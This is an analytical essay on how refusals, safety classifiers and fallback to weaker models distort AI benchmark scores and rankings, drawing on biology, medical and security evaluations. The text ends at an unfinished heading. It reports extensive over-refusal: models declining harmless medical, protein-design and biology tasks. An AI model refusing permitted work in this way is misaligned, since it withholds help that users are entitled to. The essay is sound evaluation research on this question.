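# How differing refusal policies distort comparisons between AI models and trends in their capabilities

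## What does a refusal do to a score and a ranking?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to several AI models to compare them. The usual score is the share of tasks a model solves, and readers take it as a measure of *ability*, meaning how often the model would succeed if it attempted every task. Developers advertise these scores, buyers use them to choose products, and governments use them to judge how fast AI is advancing and which models could be dangerous.

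Many developers make their models decline some requests about hacking, pathogens or poisons, and the same models often decline harmless questions that look similar. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) notes that most evaluations count a declined question as a wrong answer. The total score then depends on both a model's ability and how often it declines, so a model that declines many questions can rank below a weaker one that answers everything.

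A *refusal* is any outcome in which a model or its provider declines a task, and the *refusal rate* is the share of test items refused. The model itself may refuse because it was trained to decline certain requests, or a filter that the provider runs around the model may block the question or the answer. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a model refusal and the second an API refusal, after the programming interface where the block occurs. *Safeguards* are the training and the filters together. The *delivered score* is the share of all items that a model solves, with every refusal counted as a failure. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify, while a *closed model* is available only through its developer's service.

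A refusal is weak evidence that the model could not do the task. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 1,290 security tasks, ranging from explaining a flaw in a program to writing a working attack on it. Provider filters, including those that hand a blocked request to another model, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. In 12 of the refused tasks, the model had left a working solution in its workspace before the refusal.

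### The basic relation

Suppose that refusals have nothing to do with difficulty, so that a model would do as well on the items it refuses as on the items it answers. Then:

**delivered score = (1 − refusal rate) × ability**

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions by the rate at which it complies with dangerous requests.

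A model loses points equal to its refusal rate times its ability. At a refusal rate of 10%, a model with 90% ability loses 9 points and a model with 40% ability loses 4. If every model refused at the same rate, the gaps between their scores would shrink but their order would stay the same, so refusals can change the ranking only when the rates differ.

A real example comes from MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Okonkwo and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the questions and answered 96.6% of the rest correctly. Its published delivered score was 79.7% (0.826 × 96.6% gives 79.8%, and the difference is rounding). The three other models in the study refused almost nothing and scored between 94.3% and 96.0%. Claude Fable 5 therefore came last by a wide margin on delivered score, although on the questions it answered,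 it was level with the best of the others or slightly ahead.

The delivered score is by definition the share of items answered times the accuracy on those items, so the close match is not evidence for the formula. Taking the 96.6% as the model's ability on the whole exam, however, assumes that it would have been just as accurate on the 222 questions it never answered.

### When refusals follow difficulty

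In general, a refusal costs a point only if the model would have solved the item. This gives a version of the relation that holds whatever the model refuses:

**delivered score = ability − share of items that the model refuses but would have solved**

Consider a model with 70% ability that refuses 30 items out of 100. Its scores depend heavily on which 30 they are.

| Items the model refuses | Refused items it would have solved | Delivered score | Accuracy on answered items |
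|---|---|---|---|
| 30 that it would have failed | 0 | 70% | 100% |
| 30 unrelated to difficulty | 21 | 49% | 70% |
| 30 that it would have solved | 30 | 40% | 57% |

If a model refuses mostly hard items, the delivered score stays close to ability, but accuracy on answered items is much too high. If it refuses mostly easy items, both numbers are too low. Accuracy on answered items equals ability only in the middle row, so it is not a reliable correction for refusals.

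Both departures from the middle row occur in practice. On MedQA, the refusals fell largely on easy questions. The strict model refused 222 questions and answered 36 incorrectly, and 215 of these 258 questions were ones that all three other models got right. Even if those 215 include all 36 wrong answers, the remaining 179 were refusals. Okonkwo and colleagues also report that 92.3% of the refusals came from the exam's preclinical, basic-science part, compared with 45.1% of the answered questions. The strict model would probably have solved nearly everything it refused, so almost all of its 17-point loss is unrelated to medical knowledge.

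*BioSecBench-Function*, a benchmark of 111 biological data-analysis tasks by Wang, Xu and colleagues, shows the opposite case. Each model ran inside a harness, the software that gives it tools and instructions, and some models ran inside more than one. On the 13 tasks about how easily a pathogen spreads, Claude Opus 4.8 (also from Anthropic) solved 100% of the tasks it attempted under one harness and 58% under another. Under the first harness, the model refused tasks that it attempted and failed under the second. With refusals counted as failures, the two figures were 38% and 36%. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but it shows how leaving out refusals can turn a near-tie into a 42-point gap for the same model.

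Statisticians call data "not missing at random" when the reason an answer is missing is related to what the answer would have been. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, applies the term to refusals. One grading model declined a quarter of the items in one task, while another declined none of them when given identical prompts. Rewording a prompt could also change whether a model answered. Because models that decline different items are scored on different sets of questions, the study reports worst-case bounds alongside its estimate.

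### How the weaker model comes out ahead

We can compare two models in the simple case, where refusals are unrelated to difficulty. Model A has an ability of 70% and refuses 30% of the items, while Model B has an ability of 55% and refuses 2%.

- Model A delivers 0.70 × 70% = 49%.
- Model B delivers 0.98 × 55% = 53.9%.

Model A is better by 15 points but scores about 5 points lower, so it ranks below model B. A stays ahead as long as its answer rate times 70% exceeds 53.9%, so B overtakes it once A refuses more than about 23% of the items. The closer two models are in ability, the smaller the difference in refusal rates needed to reverse their ranking. If B had 68% ability and the same 2% refusal rate, A would fall behind at a refusal rate of about 5%.

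Counting refusals as failures has reversed rankings at the top of published tables. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored 50.3% on the tasks it attempted, ahead of xAI's Grok 4.6 at 44.1%. When refusals counted as failures, Claude Opus 5 fell to 42.3% and Grok 4.6 stayed at 44.1%, because Claude Opus 5 refused 17% of its attempts and Grok 4.6 refused only 0.6%.

The mix of questions also affects scores and rankings, because a benchmark with more sensitive items gives a strict model more to refuse. Saebo and colleagues scored models on the security requests they classed as safe, and kept refusals in the denominator. Under their main definition of "safe", Claude Opus 5.5 scored below the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Under a narrower definition, which left out some of the requests to demonstrate a flaw, Opus 5.5 led by 66.2% to 63.1%. Opus 5.5 had refused every such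 request, so the narrower definition removed only failures from its record, with no change in either model's behaviour.

### Why more test items do not help

Every benchmark score contains some random error, because a model may be lucky with the particular questions or answer differently on a second run. This error averages out as the test grows. Refusals cause a different kind of error, which statisticians call a confound, meaning a factor that influences the result and also varies with the thing being compared. The evidence is that strict and permissive models are unevenly distributed across the groups people compare, so refusals can favour some groups rather than just making the group averages less precise.

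*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent the same 141 prompts about protein research to 19 models and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. After adjustment for the type of task and the biological risk, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through the others (the most cautious interval runs from about 6 to 78). Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of prompts about harmless human proteins, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. On those same harmless prompts, Anthropic's models together refused about 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

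In security tests by Saebo and colleagues, the open-weight models refused far less often than most of the closed ones. The three open-weight models refused zero, five and ten of the 1,290 tasks, while five of the seven closed models refused all 860 requests for a demonstration or an attack. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested 52 open and closed models from ten developers on prompts that models should decline for the general public, and their refusal rates varied similarly widely, by more than 90 percentage points.

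People use benchmarks to compare models by developer, openness, release date and subject. Refusals are fairly repeatable within a given model. Weidener and colleagues matched 703 trials between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the two versions differed on whether to refuse in only six. Individual refusals can still look arbitrary. Okonkwo and colleagues found three cases of the same genetic disorder in one dataset, and their model answered two but refused the third. But this kind of inconsistency is small compared with the differences between models.

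When refusals put two models' scores in the wrong order, a larger test makes the wrong ranking more likely. Suppose the test items for models A and B are independent draws. On a test of 100 items, chance alone would still put A, the more capable model, first about one time in four, because the difference between two such scores has a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 7 points. On a test of 10,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.7 points and B wins practically every time. The extra items make the delivered scores more precise, but those scores rank the models in the wrong order of ability.

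An analyst also cannot apply a standard correction to every score. Wang and colleagues calculated how many points each of their 22 combinations of model and harness lost when refusals counted as failures. The average loss was 7 points, but the range was zero to 14. They conclude that refusals confound measures of capability rather than introduce a correctable bias.

### Two questions and two scores

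The delivered score still measures what a user can get from a model, which is the right thing to measure for many purposes. A laboratory that wants a model to run its protein-design software gains nothing from an ability that the service withholds. Refusals can also disrupt work more than a refusal rate on single questions suggests, because, as Weidener and colleagues point out, a refusal at any step of an automated process ends the process. If a model refused 5% of steps, independently of one another, only about 60% of ten-step jobs would run without a refusal.

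Ability is what a model can do. A government needs to know it to judge how much a model could help an attacker who got past the safeguards, and a researcher needs to know it to tell whether a new training method worked or how far one developer trails another. The delivered score is misleading for these purposes because a developer can lower it overnight by tightening a filter, without changing the model's ability.

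Benchmark designers disagree about which score to report first, and much of the disagreement arises because they are asking different questions. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, scores every refusal as incorrect so that all models share the same denominator and none can improve its accuracy by abstaining on difficult items. Wang and colleagues lead with accuracy on attempted tasks. They argue that a model can demonstrate capability only on questions it attempts, that counting refusals as failures penalises safeguards, and that refusal is the correct response to some hazardous tasks.

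*JMed48k* is right that excluding refusals lets a model raise its score by abstaining. In the top row of the table above, a model reaches 100% by skipping everything it would have failed. The paper's totals are misleading only if someone reads them as a measure of ability on subjects that filters block.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a test of practical molecular biology, excludes refused attempts from its scores. It marks a result as low-confidence when a model refused half or more of its attempts, and gives no score when a model refused all or nearly all of them. The low-confidence mark matters for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a perfect average on the task of designing DNA fragments but refused more than half of its attempts. Its score doesn't show how it would have done on those. Four models have no score on the benchmark's most sensitive task because three refused every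 attempt and the fourth refused more than 90%. Leaving out their scores is less misleading than reporting zeros.

Researchers who test schoolchildren face a similar problem when pupils skip questions. According to Freie Universität Berlin, Steffi Pohl, Esther Ulitzsch and Matthias von Davier argued in *Science* in 2021 for reporting the different parts of test-taking behaviour separately, since a ranking of countries can change with the weight given to each part. The parallel is imperfect, since pupils often skip questions because they are hard, whereas a filter may block a question that the model behind it could easily answer.

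That last possibility also means that a delivered score describes a model only as one particular service offered it at the time of the test. Weidener and colleagues interpret the refusals they measured as a property of the whole route to the model, including any filters, not just of its parameters.

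## How can one model hold several scores at once?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's pre-release tests, describes them as two configurations with the same parameters. Fable 5 was released to the general public with extra safeguards. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to a small number of vetted partners. Any difference between their scores on the same test under the same conditions must come from the safeguards or from ordinary variation between runs.

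The extra safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for certain topics and stop the main model from answering. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the building of frontier AI models, and "distillation", collecting a model's answers to train a competitor. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, and that for the time being they would catch most requests about biology and chemistry.

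### What happened to a flagged request

The outcome of a blocked request depended on how it was sent. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model, answered instead, and the app told the user so. Passing a blocked request to another, usually weaker, model is called *fallback*. Through the API, which most evaluators used, the default was an outright refusal, and developers had to switch fallback on themselves. Some interfaces, including the coding tool Claude Code, always used fallback. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

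A default setting could therefore decide a score. *Fallbacks*, a guide by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to its testing software, warns that a refused task normally gets a zero, which looks the same as a real failure. With fallback on, the same task gets whatever score Opus 4.8 earns.

Fallback can also affect requests that come after the flagged one. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, explains that once a conversation has fallen back, later requests usually go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. In a task with many steps, one flagged step can therefore send most of the work to the weaker model. The fallback model also has its own safeguards, so it may still refuse a blocked request.

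### What Anthropic published

The main results table in the system card has 26 rows. Fifteen give a score only for Mythos 5, seven only for Fable 5, and four for both. The Fable 5 scores include the answers that Opus 4.8 supplied. Three of the shared rows, and one row with only Mythos 5, show what difference the configuration makes:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 with fallback | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
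|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (fixing real software) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 78.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| BioMysteryBench, hard problems (biology) | 46.1% | none given | 40% | none given |

The classifiers had almost no effect on the first two tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 they triggered in 20.9% of trials, and each time Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the trial.

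The biology row lists 46.1% for Mythos 5 on the hard problems, but a Fable 5 customer should have expected something close to 40%, because Fable 5 passed most biology requests to Opus 4.8. The two rows for HealthBench, a set of medical tests, give only Mythos 5's scores, so they don't show how much the biology filters might lower Fable 5's performance on medical questions.

In rows like these, the table compares a restricted version of Anthropic's model with versions of GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that anyone could buy. This is the wrong comparison for a buyer but a better one for judging ability, although any refusals by the rival models may still be lowering their scores.

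ProgramBench is the extreme case. A model receives a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write new source code that behaves the same way. Anthropic gave no separate Fable 5 score because the cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of work altogether. Mythos 5 passed 84% to 93% of the hidden tests, depending on how many working sessions it had, and Opus 4.8 passed 79% to 88%. On the same weights, then, one could report:

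- 84% to 93% with the classifiers lifted;
- roughly Opus 4.8's 79% to 88% with fallback;
- zero with refusals counted as failures.

Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that Fable 5 topped the benchmark's leaderboard. If that ranking was based on fallback answers, it reflects Opus 4.8's performance but is listed under Fable 5's name.

Anthropic used yet another setting for some hacking tests in its launch post, running Fable 5 with blocking instead of fallback. The model made no progress on any task, which was the result Anthropic wanted because the tests were meant to show that the classifiers worked. By contrast, the system card describes Fable 5 as similar to Opus 4.8 on hacking tests, since flagged requests go to that model, and Mythos 5 as far ahead of Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits (working attacks on software flaws).

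### What outside testers published

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before launch with fallback switched on. It published a *blended score*, which counts correct answers from both Fable 5 and the fallback model. This score was 64.9 on the company's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and ranked first. Fallback occurred in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Anthropic had said that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The first figure is a share of tasks and the second a share of sessions, and a benchmark full of advanced science questions is likely to trigger biology filters more often than everyday use does.

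Vals AI, another testing company, also switched fallback on, because the API was refusing so many biology and hacking questions. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the four benchmarks mainly affected: Terminal-Bench 2.1, the graduate-level science test GPQA, and two broad tests of academic knowledge, MMLU Pro and MMMU. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, the company's overall measure, barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

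We can estimate how often Fable 5 refused from those two GPQA scores. Opus 4.8's answers account for the 37.6-point difference between them, so Fable 5 refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It answered 55.6% correctly itself, so it refused at most 44.4%. Anthropic measured Mythos 5 at 94.1% on the same 198 questions, less than a point above the blended score. Opus 4.8 does so well on this test that readers can hardly tell from the blended score that a different model handled about two in five questions.

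The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long practical tasks, separated the results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a refusal rate of about 35%, a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed without interruption, and 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The composite was 22.0%. (These figures don't quite fit together, since a 35% share of diverted tasks would give a composite of about 21.0%.)

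### A worked example from Fable 5.1

Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1, 2026, again alongside a Mythos version with identical weights, according to its *System Card* (2026). Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports scores with and without fallback and the number of tasks on which fallback models were used, which is enough to reconstruct how fallback affected the scores.

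On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Vals AI counted 267 tasks, presumably three runs of each of the benchmark's 89 tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% with fallback (227 tasks solved) and 79.03% when Vals AI counted fallback-assisted tasks as failures (211 solved). The fallback models had stepped in on 23 tasks, so 16 of those 23 succeeded. Fable 5.1 did the other 244 tasks alone and solved 211 of them, or 86.5%.

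The two published scores are related as follows:

**blended score = delivered score + share of tasks handed over × success rate on those tasks**

Here that is 79.0% + 8.6% × 69.6% = 85.0%. The same calculation works for SRE Bench, a benchmark named after site reliability engineering (keeping online services running). Fallback models ran on 195 of its 262 tasks.

| Score | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench | What it measures |
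|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 227 of 267 (85.0%) | 60 of 262 (22.9%) | What a customer with fallback switched on receives |
| Delivered | 211 of 267 (79.0%) | 28 of 262 (10.7%) | What Fable 5.1 finished without help |
| Unblocked tasks only | 211 of 244 (86.5%) | 28 of 67 (41.8%) | How well Fable 5.1 did on tasks the classifiers let through |
| Fallback-assisted tasks only | 16 of 23 (69.6%) | 32 of 195 (16.4%) | How often a task succeeded after a handover |

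None of these scores is the model's ability, but we can bound it. If Fable 5.1 would have failed all 23 blocked tasks on Terminal-Bench, its ability is 79.0%, and if it would have solved them all, its ability is 87.6%. The plausible values therefore span about nine points. On SRE Bench, the same reasoning gives a range of 10.7% to 85.1%, which is so wide that it is nearly useless.

The 41.8% success rate on unblocked SRE tasks may overstate the model's ability, because the classifiers may have let through the easier tasks. The fallback models' low success rate on the blocked tasks could mean that those tasks are harder or, more simply, that the fallback models are weaker at this work. Telling the two apart would require running the fallback models on the 67 unblocked tasks as well.

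Fallback also made a small difference in subjects with no obvious connection to hacking or biology. Without it, Fable 5.1's score fell from 55.29% to 54.33% on Vals AI's Legal Research Bench, and from 6.67% to 5.83% on a test of legal work from the company Harvey. Its score on the Vals Index fell from 67.87% to 66.85%.

Anthropic's table for Fable 5.1 mixed the two scoring rules. Zeeb (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*, notes that on OSWorld 2.0 both Fable versions got a zero wherever safeguards intervened, but on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, only the older Fable 5 got zeros for this reason. On most other tests, Opus models completed the blocked tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on AutomationBench and Fable 5 scored 17.1%. Zeeb attributes part of this gap to the zeros, but that part is probably very small. In June, Anthropic had reported 17.4%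 for Fable 5 with fallback, so unless the test or the set-up had changed, the stricter rule lowered the model's score by only about 0.3 points.

### When the scoring choice changed the ranking

In Anthropic's June run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, whether Fable 5 ranked ahead of its closest rivals depends on how refusals are counted. With fallback to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, just above GPT-5.5 (83.4%) and Opus 4.8 alone (82.7%). Anthropic didn't publish a score with refusals counted as failures, but it could have been at most 79.1%, below both rivals, because 20.9% of trials hit a refusal. The true figure is probably lower. If Fable 5 did as well on its unblocked trials as Mythos 5 did overall (88%), it would have scored about 70% without fallback, roughly level with Gemini 3.1 Pro (70.7%).

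GPQA Diamond is the other clear reversal, with its fall of 92 places.

Fable 5 stayed first on the Vals Index when refusals were counted as failures. It lost only 0.2 points, and Opus 4.8, the previous leader, was about 5 points behind. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 was behind GPT-5.5 both on all tasks (22.0% vs. 24.0%) and on only those that Fable 5 did alone (22.8% vs. 23.8%). On the tasks it did alone, Fable 5 was well ahead of Opus 4.8, which scored 15.8%.

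Artificial Analysis published only blended scores, so Fable 5's own contribution is harder to determine. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, Fable 5 scored 53%, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions as the fallback. Opus 4.8 came second with just under 46%. If it answered those fallback questions correctly about as often as the rest, it contributed about 4 points to Fable 5's score. Without them, Fable 5 would have scored about 49% and still ranked first.

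The scores are closer on the overall Intelligence Index, where Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by about 3.5 points and GPT-5.5 by about 5. If every task counted equally and Opus 4.8 got at least 44% of the diverted 8% right, its answers added more than 3.5 points to Fable 5's score. Without them, Fable 5 would have dropped to second. This is only a rough guide because the index combines ten tests, but Fable 5's first place may well have depended on fallback.

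For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) again published a blended score of 66, compared with 63 for Claude Opus 5 and 61 for both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.6. This time it reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens (the small pieces of text that models generate). This figure can't be compared with the 8% of tasks in June, because a blocked task may use many tokens or very few. It also doesn't show whether the 3-point lead over Opus 5 would remain without fallback.

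On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the command-line test, the order was the same with either configuration. Zeeb lists Mythos 5.1 at 60.9% and Fable 5.1 at 55.8%, both ahead of Opus 5 (52.3%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (37.3%).

### Who should get the credit?

The argument for blended scores is that they describe the product. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that if a request ends up with Opus 4.8, the result should count, because that is what the model can do as Anthropic offers it. He would also have liked separate scores for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the rate at which the safeguards trigger. His argument seems right for people who use Anthropic's apps. The app answers a flagged question with Opus 4.8, so a score of zero wouldn't reflect what the user gets.

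The main objection is that a blended score measures a pair of models. Suppose two companies have equally capable models with equally strict filters, but only one has a strong second model to fall back on. That company would get the higher blended score. In principle, anyone could build such a pair by resending one company's refused requests to another company's model, and nobody would credit the first company with the result. Blended scores also change when the fallback model does. Fable 5.1 could fall back on Opus 5, which didn't exist when Fable 5 came out, so some of the improvement between the two versions' blended scores may come from Opus 5. And API customers who keep the default setting don't get fallback at all.

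Counting refusals as failures avoids these problems. Fable 5 gets credit only for what it finished itself, and every company faces the same rule. The score also accurately reflects what a customer gets through the API with fallback off.

As a measure of ability, though, the delivered score can be badly wrong, as the 55.6% on GPQA Diamond shows. On long tasks, it also gives no credit for any useful work the model did before a classifier intervened. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, found that on most of its benchmarks the majority of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median case, the model had already written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. LatchBio recommends enabling a fallback model to preserve that progress. If the fallback model then finishes the job, a blended score gives Fable all of the credit, while a delivered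 score gives it none.

Neither score is a good basis for judging which company has the most capable model. Mythos 5's scores come closer because they leave out most of the extra filtering. They may still be slightly too low, since Anthropic lifted the safeguards only in some areas and any refusals learned in training are in the shared weights. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* correctly objects that scores without the classifiers describe a version the public can't use, but this matters only to someone choosing a product. The article's other objection, that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, applies to both of Fable's scores. Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July with a new cybersecurity classifier, and Mercor measured its score on a coding benchmark at roughly 10 points below its June result, although it still ranked first.

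## Do open-weight models refuse less, and does that change who ranks first?

Developers can put filters around a model they run as an online service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but they largely lose that option if they publish the model's parameters, because anyone can then run it on their own computers without the filters. The UK's AISI notes that open-weight release leaves developers with fewer safeguards, especially in fields like hacking, where attackers and defenders need the same skills. We should therefore expect open-weight models to refuse less, and to gain on closed models in any test that counts refusals as failures.

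### The contrast in a security test

The clearest evidence is CyberDualEval, from November 2026. Saebo and colleagues took 430 software flaws, most of them from real programs, and wrote three requests about each:

- An analysis request asks the model to find a flaw in a program and explain it.
- A demonstration request asks for something that shows the flaw is real, such as a file that crashes the program.
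- An exploit request asks for a working attack, for example one that runs the attacker's own code on a server.

Each of the 1,290 requests started with a clean workspace, so a refusal at one stage didn't affect the next.

The seven closed models in the test, two from Anthropic and five from OpenAI, refused 5,614 of 9,030 requests (62%). The three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 and MiMo V2.6 Pro, refused 15 of 3,870 (0.4%).

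A demonstration that runs a command of the attacker's choice is nearly an attack already, so it is much more dangerous than one that only crashes a program and leaves the attacker with most of the work still to do. Three security experts rated the danger of every demonstration on a four-point scale. The researchers classed the top two levels as risky, along with all the exploit requests, and built automatic checks for 162 of these requests.

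| Model | Demonstration requests refused | Risky requests solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 10% | 41.4% |
| The three open-weight models | under 3% | 59.3% to 63.6% |

The delivered scores in the right-hand column rank the models in exact order of their willingness to comply. Refusals matched the danger of the demonstrations much less closely. Opus 4.8 refused 93% of the less dangerous demonstrations but only 76% of the more dangerous ones.

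### Why the test cannot rank the models that refused

The five models tied at zero probably differ in capability, but the test can't show how. Each refused every request, so its ability on these requests could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Excluding the refusals leaves no answers to score. Any work done before refusing might have hinted at ability, but GPT-6 Astra stopped immediately in 863 of its 865 refusals.

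A comparison of two models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 generation suggests that the zeros are misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 41.4% of the risky requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. In the biology benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where both models attempted about two thirds of their runs, Sol did slightly better than Terra on attempted tasks under both harnesses (38% to 34%, and 32% to 29%). Skill in biology doesn't guarantee skill in hacking, but it would be odd if Sol were better than Terra at one and had no ability in the other.

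The researchers could check answers to 239 of the safe requests (190 analyses and 49 demonstrations). Based on their percentages, the lowest-scoring open-weight model solved 148 of these and Opus 5.5 solved 147, even though Opus 5.5 refused all 49 demonstrations.

Opus 5.5 therefore solved 147 of the 190 analyses (77%). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved at most 140 (74%), because that was its total for all requests under the narrower definition of "safe", which still includes every analysis. Opus 5.5 was better than DeepSeek at the only kind of safe task that both attempted, but had a lower combined score. The published figures don't show whether it also beat the other two open-weight models at analysis.

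Refusals have also disrupted other testers' comparisons. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, published by The Next Web, reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking and biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking benchmark on it. On a drug-research benchmark, LatchBio got answers from Claude Fable 5.1 on only 7 of 100 tasks. It wrote that such gaps made a numerical comparison with Opus 5 very difficult, and described examples of better reasoning instead. I would trust a missing score here more than one that counts refusals as zero. Seven tasks would be a tiny sample even if they were chosen at random, and LatchBio found that the refusals clustered in particular subjects.

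The set-up of CyberDualEval also makes small differences between open-weight and closed models hard to interpret:

- **Harness.** The Anthropic models ran in Claude Code, the OpenAI models in OpenAI's Codex, and the open-weight models in a general-purpose agent from Inspect, AISI's testing software.
- **Reasoning effort.** The researchers kept each provider's default, which was medium for all the OpenAI models and Opus 5.5, high for DeepSeek and the maximum for GLM 5.3.
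- **Number of runs.** Each model attempted each request once.

Any of these could explain a difference of a few points in success, but the difference in refusals is much harder to explain this way. Harnesses do affect refusals. LatchBio saw Fable 5.1 refuse 49.3% of the tasks on one benchmark under one harness and 16.8% under another. But even a swing that large would account for only about half of the gap between 62% and 0.4%.

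### A change of leader among closed models

Refusals can also decide who ranks first when every model is closed, as they did for Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 in BioSecBench-Function. The company LatchBio built this benchmark to test whether models can interpret experiments on viruses, bacteria and toxins. One task, for example, asks whether a new coronavirus variant escapes an antibody drug strongly enough to reject the drug. Wang and colleagues ran each of their 22 configurations (pairings of a model with a harness) three times on all 111 tasks, for 7,326 runs in all. They report two measures:

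- **Endpoint pass rate** = correct runs ÷ (correct + incorrect runs). Refusals drop out, while timeouts and errors count as incorrect.
- **Overall pass rate** = correct runs ÷ all runs. Refusals count as failures, so this is the delivered score.

They calculate each rate separately for every task and then average across tasks.

| Configuration | Runs refused | Endpoint pass rate (rank) | Overall pass rate (rank) |
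|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 17% | 50.3% (1st) | 42.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in PI | 31% | 44.6% (3rd) | 31% (11th) |
| Grok 4.6 in Grok Build | 0.6% | 44.1% (4th) | 44.1% (1st) |

The scoring rule moves Grok 4.6 from fourth to first, although it solves no additional tasks. An older xAI model, Grok 4.5, rises from 15th to 9th in the same way. OpenAI's configurations refused 31.4% of their runs and Anthropic's 24.6%, compared with 3.9% for Google's and 0.68% for xAI's. xAI's models are closed, but they gained from the rule just as the open-weight models did in the security test.

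Opus 5 trails the other leading model, Grok 4.6, by 1.8 points on the overall pass rate, but it refused 17% of its runs. It would have drawn level by solving about one in ten of those runs, or about one in seven if Grok 4.6 had also solved the few it refused.

That is a low bar for a model that solved half the tasks it attempted. Many of the refused tasks also seem solvable. On the 13 tasks about how easily a pathogen spreads, counting refusals as failures cut Opus 5's score from 86% to 41%, while Grok 4.6 solved 69% of them. Opus 5 is probably more capable on this benchmark, but with only 111 tasks, chance could account for either model's lead.

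A companion benchmark, BioSecBench-Refusal, built by LatchBio and American Wetware, measures refusals directly. For LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Wintermute and colleagues gave 16 configurations of ten closed models the same 61 "routine" tasks, adapted from published research. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. If two models could each complete 60% of the tasks when they didn't refuse, and refusals were unrelated to difficulty, the model that refused 7% of the time would have a delivered score of 56%, and the model that refused 74% of the time would have one of 16%.

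Tasks described as "routine" aren't necessarily harmless. One of them, designing small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, resembles work on antivenoms but mentions a toxin. Wintermute and colleagues say that developers may reasonably set different thresholds for such work, and that even an ideal model might refuse some of it.

They also wrote 46 tasks with a concealed hazard, such as a request to produce a protein whose toxicity can be discovered by inspecting an attached file. Refusal rates on these ran from 1% to 62%, and most configurations refused them less often than the routine tasks. The two rates were closely correlated across configurations (r = 0.91). The researchers attribute this to filters reacting mostly to words like "pathogen" in the request. If so, a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model understands the biology well enough to spot the danger.

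### When is the delivered score right for judging misuse?

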